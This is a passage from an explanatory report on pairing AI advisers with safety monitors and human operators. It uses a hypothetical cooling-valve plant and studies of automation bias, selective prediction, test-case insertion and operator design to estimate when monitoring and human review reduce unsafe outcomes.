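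Training that only removed errors could have lowered coverage, but it couldn't have made the monitored car less safe. Some situations that the monitor couldn't handle must therefore have come up more often with C5 than with C2. That fits Adelard's warning that retraining can introduce new errors.

The experiment shows only that this can happen, which is all Terrosi and colleagues claim. Their car was very immature, and even its best controller would have crashed about every three and a half kilometres without the monitor. They report no confidence intervals, so the small difference in default traffic could be chance, although the differences at the other three traffic levels were in the same direction. The replay method also meant that a false alarm could never cause a crash. The result is a reason not to trust old coverage figures, but it isn't an argument against monitors, because every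 controller was safer with the monitor than without it.

The same thing could happen in the valve plant. Its operators handle alerts well (*r* = 0.95) but have stopped looking closely at unflagged advice (*u* = 0.3), which gives 11.5 unsafe outcomes a year. The supplier retrains the AI and halves its errors from 100 to 50. The update removes 60 errors that the monitor used to flag and adds ten plausible ones that it misses:

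| | Flagged errors | Missed errors | Coverage | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 90 | 10 | 90% | 4.5 + 7 = 11.5 |
| New AI | 30 | 20 | 60% | 1.5 + 14 = 15.5 |

If the plant assumed coverage was still 90 per cent, it would expect only about six unsafe outcomes a year from the new AI.

Terrosi and colleagues also ask, but did not test, whether using the monitor's alerts to train the controller would reduce coverage even more. Alerts are attractive training data because they already record possible errors, but the AI would learn to avoid only the errors that the monitor can already catch. They conclude that engineers need to assess the AI and the monitor together after every change to the AI, which takes much more work than testing each separately.

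### The Ohio State study of nurses

People's errors depend on the AI's errors too. Researchers at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge how likely hospital patients were to need emergency care. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, and every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

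- no help from the AI
- an AI prediction, shown as a percentage, of whether the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they reported high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

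Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, report that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are based on concern ratings rather than missed emergencies, so they can't be used directly in the break-even condition.

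People easily judged some cases on their own that the AI struggled with, but they consistently got these cases wrong when the screen showed a misleading prediction. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the effect of the annotations.

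The valve plant therefore can't work out *h* by testing its operators and its AI separately. If operators working unaided choose an unsafe setting in 5 per cent of the situations where the AI goes wrong, multiplying gives an estimate of five out of 100 unsafe recommendations getting through. The real number could be 30, because the operators see the AI's answer before they decide.

The study had no safety monitor, so it can't show whether an alert would have made people distrust a misleading prediction or whether the red bar would have swayed them anyway. Most participants were students, and the 12 nurses were too few to show whether licensed staff would resist bad predictions better. Participants reviewed old cases and had no other patients to look after. On a busy ward, they might have relied on the AI more, or relied on it less because they knew their patients well.

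### Testing people and AI together

Morey and colleagues draw three rules from this work. Organisations should test an AI system together with the people who will use it. They should include difficult cases in which the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between, and report the results for each kind separately. They shouldn't rely on fixing each failure that a test reveals, because every test misses some weaknesses and fixes can add new ones. They should aim to help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

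The second rule matters because a good average can hide very poor results in a few cases. Suppose the AI in the nursing study were strongly right in 95 per cent of cases and badly misleading in 5 per cent. The midpoints of the two ranges would then give an average improvement of roughly 50 per cent, even though the nurse would have done far better alone for one patient in 20.

Morey and colleagues developed the method they recommend, Joint Activity Testing, so they have an interest in it. They acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone and takes expertise to plan. Their main point still seems right, because neither the nurses' results without AI nor the AI's accuracy by itself would have revealed how badly the two could do together.

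### A test plan for the valve plant

A joint test has to supply the four numbers in the break-even condition, and *q* as well:

| Number | Who or what takes part | What the plant counts |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Operators and the AI, before installation | Unsafe advice that ends in a safe setting |
| *c* | The AI and the monitor, without operators | Unsafe advice that raises an alert |
| *r* | Operators, the AI and the monitor | Flagged unsafe advice that ends in a safe setting |
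| *u* | Operators, the AI and the monitor | Unflagged unsafe advice that ends in a safe setting |
| *q* | Operators, the AI and the monitor | False alarms that end in an unsafe setting |

The test could run as follows:

1. Engineers collect unsafe recommendations that the current AI has actually made, in the plant or on a digital twin. They decide which are unsafe without looking at the monitor's output. If they simply searched the alert log, they would find only the errors that the monitor catches, and *c* would come out at 100 per cent.
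2. They run these recommendations through the monitor to measure *c*, then reduce it for the time the monitor is out of service. With 2 per cent downtime, 90 per cent becomes about 88.
3. Before installation, operators work long simulator shifts with the AI alone. The engineers calculate *h* separately for the errors that the monitor would flag and those it would miss.
4. After installation, the same operators work similar shifts with new cases and the monitor running, once after three months and again after a year. These shifts give *r*, *u* and *q*.
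5. After each update to the AI, engineers repeat the first two steps. If the new errors are of a different kind, operators repeat the simulator shifts too.

The plant has to measure *h* before it installs the monitor. Once operators have worked with the monitor for a year, switching it off won't bring back their old habits, so a low score with it off will make the monitor look more useful than it is. A company with several plants should also stagger the installations, in case something else changes in the meantime.

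Measuring *u* in realistic simulator shifts is difficult because only about one unflagged recommendation in a thousand is unsafe in real operation. At that rate, an exercise would need weeks of simulator time per error, but an error every hour would keep operators unusually alert and overstate *u*. One or two errors in a full shift of ordinary work is a sensible compromise, though the plant should treat the resulting *u* as an upper estimate.

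Small samples limit the precision of the estimates. Suppose each of the five operators meets four unflagged errors a year in the simulator and catches 30 per cent of them. With 20 observations, the 95 per cent margin of error on *u* is about 20 percentage points, but at 90 per cent coverage that margin amounts to only two unsafe outcomes a year.

The uncertainty in *r* is more serious. If operators resolve 80 per cent of 90 genuine alerts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, or more than seven unsafe outcomes, which exceeds the monitor's estimated benefit of five in that case. The plant might not be able to tell from a full year of real alerts whether the monitor had helped, and grouped errors would widen the margin. The plant would learn most by pooling results with similar plants and spending its simulator time mainly on *r*. With a low-coverage monitor, it would have to spend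 far more of that time on *u*.

### The case for less human intervention

Everything so far assumes that the operator's review is useful. Some control-room researchers argue that once automation is reliable enough, people who second-guess it mostly add delays and mistakes. The pooled experiments on degrees of automation support this view for routine work. The best practical example is probably the rule that pilots follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller.

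This argument can be strong, as in the valve plant example. Let *k* be the share of sound recommendations that operators replace with an unsafe setting. Before the monitor was added, operators stopped 70 unsafe recommendations and replaced 9,900*k* sound ones with unsafe settings, so their review reduced unsafe outcomes only if *k* was below about 0.7 per cent. This limit falls as the AI improves. If the AI makes only ten unsafe recommendations a year and operators still stop 70 per cent of them, *k* has to be below 0.07 per cent.

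With a monitor, the case for skipping the operator's review is even stronger for unflagged advice, which contains 9,702 sound recommendations and ten unsafe ones a year. If *u* is 0.3, the review stops three of the unsafe ones. But if *k* is just 0.1 per cent, it also spoils about ten sound ones. Sending unflagged advice straight to the valve would therefore avoid a net total of about seven unsafe outcomes a year.

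But operators would then handle only the flagged cases, which could make them worse at taking over. If *r* fell from 0.80 to 0.72 as a result, the plant would have about seven more unsafe outcomes after alerts, which would cancel the gain. Whether less intervention is safer therefore depends on how often operators spoil good advice and how much worse they get at taking over when they intervene less often, and few plants are likely to know either figure.

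The argument also holds only if the AI stays reliable. Adelard points out that a model tends to perform best on the conditions most common in its training data, and that sensor wear or changes in how a plant runs can gradually move it away from those conditions. Someone must also still be able to stop the system. In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed each aircraft's nose down, and the crews could not regain control in time.

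Adelard sets a stricter condition for AI that acts without human approval. Unless there is major progress in assurance, it expects full autonomy to be suitable only where engineers can show that everything the system might do is safe, for example because a robot is physically confined to an enclosed space. Engineers could also let an AI adjust settings within a range if every combination in that range is safe. Adelard adds that a random number generator would meet this condition too, so the company would still have to show that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment. The valve plant does not meet the safety condition, because 40 per cent is a permitted setting and is unsafe whenever the plant needs 60.

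## Designs that keep the operator involved

A setting of 40 per cent passes the valve monitor's checks even when the plant needs 60, so the plant still depends on an operator who can tell the difference. Simulator training exercises that ability on a few days a year. The design of the screen and the working day affects it on every shift, and five designs are worth comparing:

| Design | In the valve plant | Side effect it targets |
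|---|---|---|
| Continuous margins | Bars show how close each value is to the monitor's limits | Alerts that come as a surprise |
| Own judgement first | The operator enters a setting before the AI's appears | Approving advice without working anything out |
| Scheduled manual work | Each operator works without advice for an hour a week | Loss of skill |
| Known test cases | The system sometimes shows bad advice under a green light and keeps it from reaching the valve | Complacency |
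| Explicit withholding | When the monitor withholds advice, the screen shows what the operator now has to decide | Confusion after an alert |

Experiments on withheld advice test conditions fairly similar to those of an operator with an AI adviser and a safety monitor. The evidence for the other four designs comes from less similar conditions.

### Showing how close the limits are

When the river thermometer fails at night, its reading drifts down from 12 °C. The operator sees a green light until the reading reaches the limit of the AI's tested range, then a red one with six minutes left to respond. A bar showing the distance to that limit would give an earlier warning. If the limit is 2 °C and the reading falls by 2 °C an hour, the bar would shrink for five hours before the light turned red. An operator who looked at it when the reading was 6 °C would have two hours before the alert to ask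 why the river seemed to be cooling so fast and to check a second thermometer.

A margin display covers only what the monitor checks. When a dirty flow sensor reads high, every bar shows a comfortable margin, and three such bars might reassure an operator more than one green light does. The bars also bring back some of the complexity that the single light removed. Showing only the smallest margin, with its trend over the past few hours, might be a reasonable compromise.

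*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) gives this design some indirect support. It tested whether people judge an AI's advice better when they can see the conditions behind it. In two online studies of 90 people each, participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, while others went straight to charts of the proposed trajectory. Everyone made an initial decision, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

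In the second study, the AI was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather, which participants had to discover for themselves. Those who saw the conditions agreed with its wrong verdicts significantly less often (p = 0.0006), but still did so about 40 per cent of the time. They reported more effort and mental demand. However, these participants also learned whether the AI rated the conditions as risky, and these ratings were always right, which may explain part of the benefit.

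A related approach is to show operators several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, an AI tool in the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives operators evidence for and against a range of actions instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. A similar tool for the valve plant could show the predicted outlet temperature with the valve at 40, 50 and 60 per cent, which might expose an error that a margin would not show. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this approach to reduce over-reliance and under-reliance, but they present a design framework, not a trial.

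### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

If an operator enters a setting of 60 before seeing the AI's recommendation of 40, the difference is a reason to check the plant again. Each entry also gives the operator practice in choosing a setting. Over months, the entries would show whether an operator's unaided judgement was getting worse, which is hard to see when operators only approve the AI's advice.

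Every participant in the Mars experiment decided before seeing the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters. It does show that deciding first gives limited protection against deferring to the AI. In the first study, where the AI was always right, people who hadn't seen the conditions were the most likely to drop their own decision for the AI's. That improved their results, but they would have been just as exposed to a wrong verdict. The valve operator therefore needs to see the plant trends on screen when entering a setting, or the entry will be a guess that the operator readily abandons.

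The main drawback is the time required. At five minutes each, entries for all 10,000 recommendations would take about 833 hours a year. The plant could require entries for a random tenth of them, which would take 83 hours and give each operator about 200 practice decisions. But the sample would include only about one of the ten unsafe recommendations that the monitor misses each year, so the entries would help operators' skills much more than they would help catch errors.

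An operator in a hurry could also type the valve's current position, and the log entry would look like an independent judgement. Comparing entries with the valve's position at the time would reveal the habit. The plant would have to suspend the requirement when the outlet temperature was rising quickly, because the exercise takes five minutes and the operator might have only six left.

### Scheduled manual work

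If five operators each work manually for an hour a week, that comes to 260 hours a year, or about 300 settings made without advice at the plant's usual rate. If operators choose badly 2 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, six of those settings would be unsafe, compared with about one if the operators used the AI and the monitor. The five extra unsafe settings equal the monitor's whole benefit in the case where it reduced unsafe outcomes from 30 to 25.

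Practising when conditions are steady should lower the error rate. The plant could also show the AI's recommendation after the operator enters each setting but before the valve moves, rather than at the end of the hour. This makes the practice somewhat less realistic, because the operator knows a second answer is coming, but practising without one is safer in the simulator.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested a system that assigned manual tasks according to the operator's vigilance instead of a timetable. Fourteen professional controllers supervised simulated traffic around an airport, with automation doing most of the work. The system estimated their vigilance from brain activity and eye movements. When vigilance fell, it returned some tasks to them, such as formally accepting aircraft into their sector. Each controller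 worked one session with the system on and one with it off.

Vigilance fell during long periods of high automation, and returning tasks to the controllers counteracted the fall. Brain and eye measurements, performance and the controllers' own ratings all supported this. However, controllers got no tasks back when the system was off, so the benefit may have come from having something to do. If so, returning tasks on a fixed timetable could work as well, without any electrodes. The main reason for scheduling manual work in the valve plant is to preserve skill over months or years, and two sessions can't show whether it does that.

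### Inserting known test cases

Airports have long included test cases in routine bag screening. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, presses a button if they suspect a threat. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that the screener gets a message after finding a projected image, missing one, or reporting a threat where the software had projected nothing.

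Test cases are used because people miss things they rarely see. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when 50 per cent did. They also raised fewer false alarms and looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. Adding test cases should therefore make people search more, but may also lead to more false alarms.

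*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. The software projected a threat onto 2.9 per cent of bags. Scores on these images predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This supports using projected threats to measure performance, but the study had no comparison group without them, so it can't show that they improve detection.

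In the valve plant, the system might show 40 per cent under a green light when engineers know that the plant needs 60. If the operator accepts the recommendation, the software blocks the setting and explains the error. If the operator rejects it, the software confirms that this was a test and shows the real recommendation. Immediate feedback matters because an operator who thinks a real error is only a test won't look for the dirty sensor behind it. A test should change only the recommendation, because the operator must always be able to trust the plant readings.

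At the airport's rate, the plant would run about 290 tests a year, or 58 per operator. Together they would measure *u*, the share of unflagged errors that operators catch, to within about 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the simulator sessions described earlier. Individual scores would take much longer. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that scores reflect only real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. If *r* is the reliability of a test, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

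*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a *k* of about 1.7, or about 170 cases. At 58 cases a year, an operator would need about three years.

The safety gain could be small. If the tests raised *u* from 0.3 to 0.6, three fewer unsafe recommendations a year would reach the valve. That gain would disappear if more suspicious operators replaced three of the 9,702 sound, unflagged recommendations with unsafe settings, or if the software failed to block three accepted test cases out of more than 100. If the monitor caught only 48 per cent of unsafe advice, the same rise in *u* would prevent about 16 unsafe outcomes, so test cases make more sense where the monitor is weak.

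Operators may also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. About 34 per cent showed a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to find artefacts instead of threats. The valve plant could reduce this problem by testing operators with errors that its own AI has made in similar conditions.

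A more radical version comes from the nuclear industry. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, suggests using language models' tendency to make things up to give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to stay active. He calls this a wild idea and reports no test of it. Unlike a projected threat, a model's spontaneous error has no known right answer, so software could not reliably block it or give the operator feedback.

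### What the operator sees when the monitor withholds advice

In selective prediction, an AI answers only when its answer is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. Researchers have often estimated the joint accuracy of the AI and the person by combining the AI's answers with answers that people had given earlier without an AI. This assumes that people decide the same way when an AI has left the decision to them.

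Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested that assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). They asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 difficult images that the AI had left to people, 20 under each of four conditions. The researchers chose the images so that the AI's prediction was right for half of them.

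People were right 58.4 per cent of the time when they saw no message and 61.9 per cent when they learned only that the AI had deferred to them. When they also saw its prediction, they were right about 59 per cent of the time, judging by the reported averages. Bondi and colleagues suggested that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. The researchers doubted that the same pattern would hold for other tasks, and later work with clinicians partly supports that doubt.

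Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and each condition called for a different treatment. Clinicians first handled three cases without AI, then six with it. In those six, a random half or so saw all the AI's predictions. For the rest, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and the screen stated that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or the system would have withheld it:

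| | Without AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions reduced unneeded treatments to the level seen without AI, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The predictions shown for the other conditions may also have drawn their attention.

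Tiredness or a change of pace could also have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, because the cases without AI always came first and both groups missed about the same share afterwards. However, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had. Tiredness should have affected clinicians with and without that experience, although this comparison was exploratory and they also differed in age and profession. The system also used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so it caught every wrong prediction, which no real monitor can do.

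The valve plant could face a similar problem if its AI recommended a valve position, a pump speed and a fan speed together. If the monitor withheld only the valve position and left that field blank, an operator might easily set the pump and the fan and leave the valve alone. The screen should instead show that the valve still needs a decision and which check failed, and keep the task open until the operator enters a setting or confirms the current one.

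Whether to hide the advice at all depends on how often it is sound. In the wildlife experiment, showing the AI's prediction, without mentioning that it had deferred, raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images where the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. If *p* is the share of withheld advice that is sound, showing it helps on average when

5.1*p* > 8.7(1 − *p*),

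which means when *p* is above about 63 per cent. About 69 per cent of the valve monitor's alerts are false, so by this measure the operator would do slightly better seeing the advice. If engineers reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, only 39 per cent of flagged advice would be sound, and hiding it would be better.

Figures from wildlife photographs aren't enough to answer the question for a cooling system, where following one bad setting may do far more harm than missing a good one. It might be safer to hide the AI's advice until the operator has entered a setting, then show it with the reason for the alert. Operators could then compare their setting with the AI's without having started from the AI's number. Neither experiment tested this sequence.

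### When the designs get in each other's way

The designs that involve the operator most also take the most time, and people may resent them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. Most began by regrading every answer but found this inefficient and frustrating. They preferred to focus on cases where they could make a difference, such as a student close to failing.

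The groups then drew interfaces on paper. One idea was to include a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so that overseers wouldn't feel obliged to regrade everything. Faas and colleagues used the workshops and research on job design to derive 12 considerations, including varied work, a clear role, feedback, some choice over how to check, and contact with colleagues. They offer these as points for reflection, and the workshops can't show whether overseers catch more errors with interfaces built this way.

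Asking operators to enter their own setting makes them redo the AI's work. In grading, where the overseer has 20 minutes for 82 answers, redoing everything would defeat the purpose of the AI. The valve plant gets about 27 recommendations a day, so entering every setting would take a little over two hours across all shifts. Operators in a quiet plant may have time for this, and the repeated work maintains their skill. In a busy control room, it would be more realistic to have them enter their own setting for a random sample of recommendations.

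Participants also wanted to start by checking the answers in which the AI had the least confidence. This uses limited time efficiently, but it would steer valve operators away from confident mistakes, which a monitor is also likely to miss, so some of the checking should be random. One group's idea of a shared board for odd answers would transfer more easily. It would let all five operators learn from each bad recommendation that one of them caught under a green light. Each operator receives only about two such recommendations a year and may catch neither.

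Using all of these designs together would probably be a mistake, because margin bars, entry fields, predicted temperatures and reasons for alerts would crowd a screen that the operator may have to read in a hurry. Test cases also add little if operators already enter every setting first, because the entries show who is still working out an answer. A clear message about withheld advice is the easiest design to start with, since it appears only when there is an alert. The plant could add random entries next, and use test cases if *u* is low.

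### A narrower task or a safe automatic state

All five designs are meant to prepare the operator for a difficult job. Another approach is to make the job easier, either by giving the AI less to do or by making the plant safe before the operator has to act.

The first option, which Bye describes as confinement, is to restrict a learning system's inputs and outputs. Engineers can then test it for that one use, and separate safety systems can limit the consequences if it fails. The safety claim then rests on conventional equipment rather than the AI. In the valve plant, the AI might advise only at steady load and within a range of settings that are all safe in those conditions. Operators would handle load changes themselves, which would also give them regular manual work. This makes sense only if they handle those changes more safely alone than with the AI and the monitor.

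An automatic safe state gives the operator more time after an alert. Suppose the valve opens fully whenever the monitor withholds a recommendation, and the plant can tolerate the extra cooling for 30 minutes. The operator who needed seven minutes and had only six now has 30. Opening the valve fully also requires no reading from the failed thermometer. A fallback that used the same faulty sensor could fail along with the AI.

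With 288 alerts a year, the plant would overcool automatically nearly every day, about two-thirds of the time unnecessarily. Repeated temperature swings might damage the equipment. The safe state also only gives the operator more time, so the operator needs as much skill as before.

Some systems have no safe state they can hold. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, an immediate stop can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load, so the robot may need a planned sequence that reduces risk for that task. An aircraft in flight can't stop either, though it may be able to hold a steady course while the crew works out what is wrong. For a patient with respiratory failure, withholding treatment is one of the errors clinicians are trying to avoid, and any default treatment could be wrong for that patient. In such cases the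 design has to keep someone ready to decide, because waiting can also do harm.
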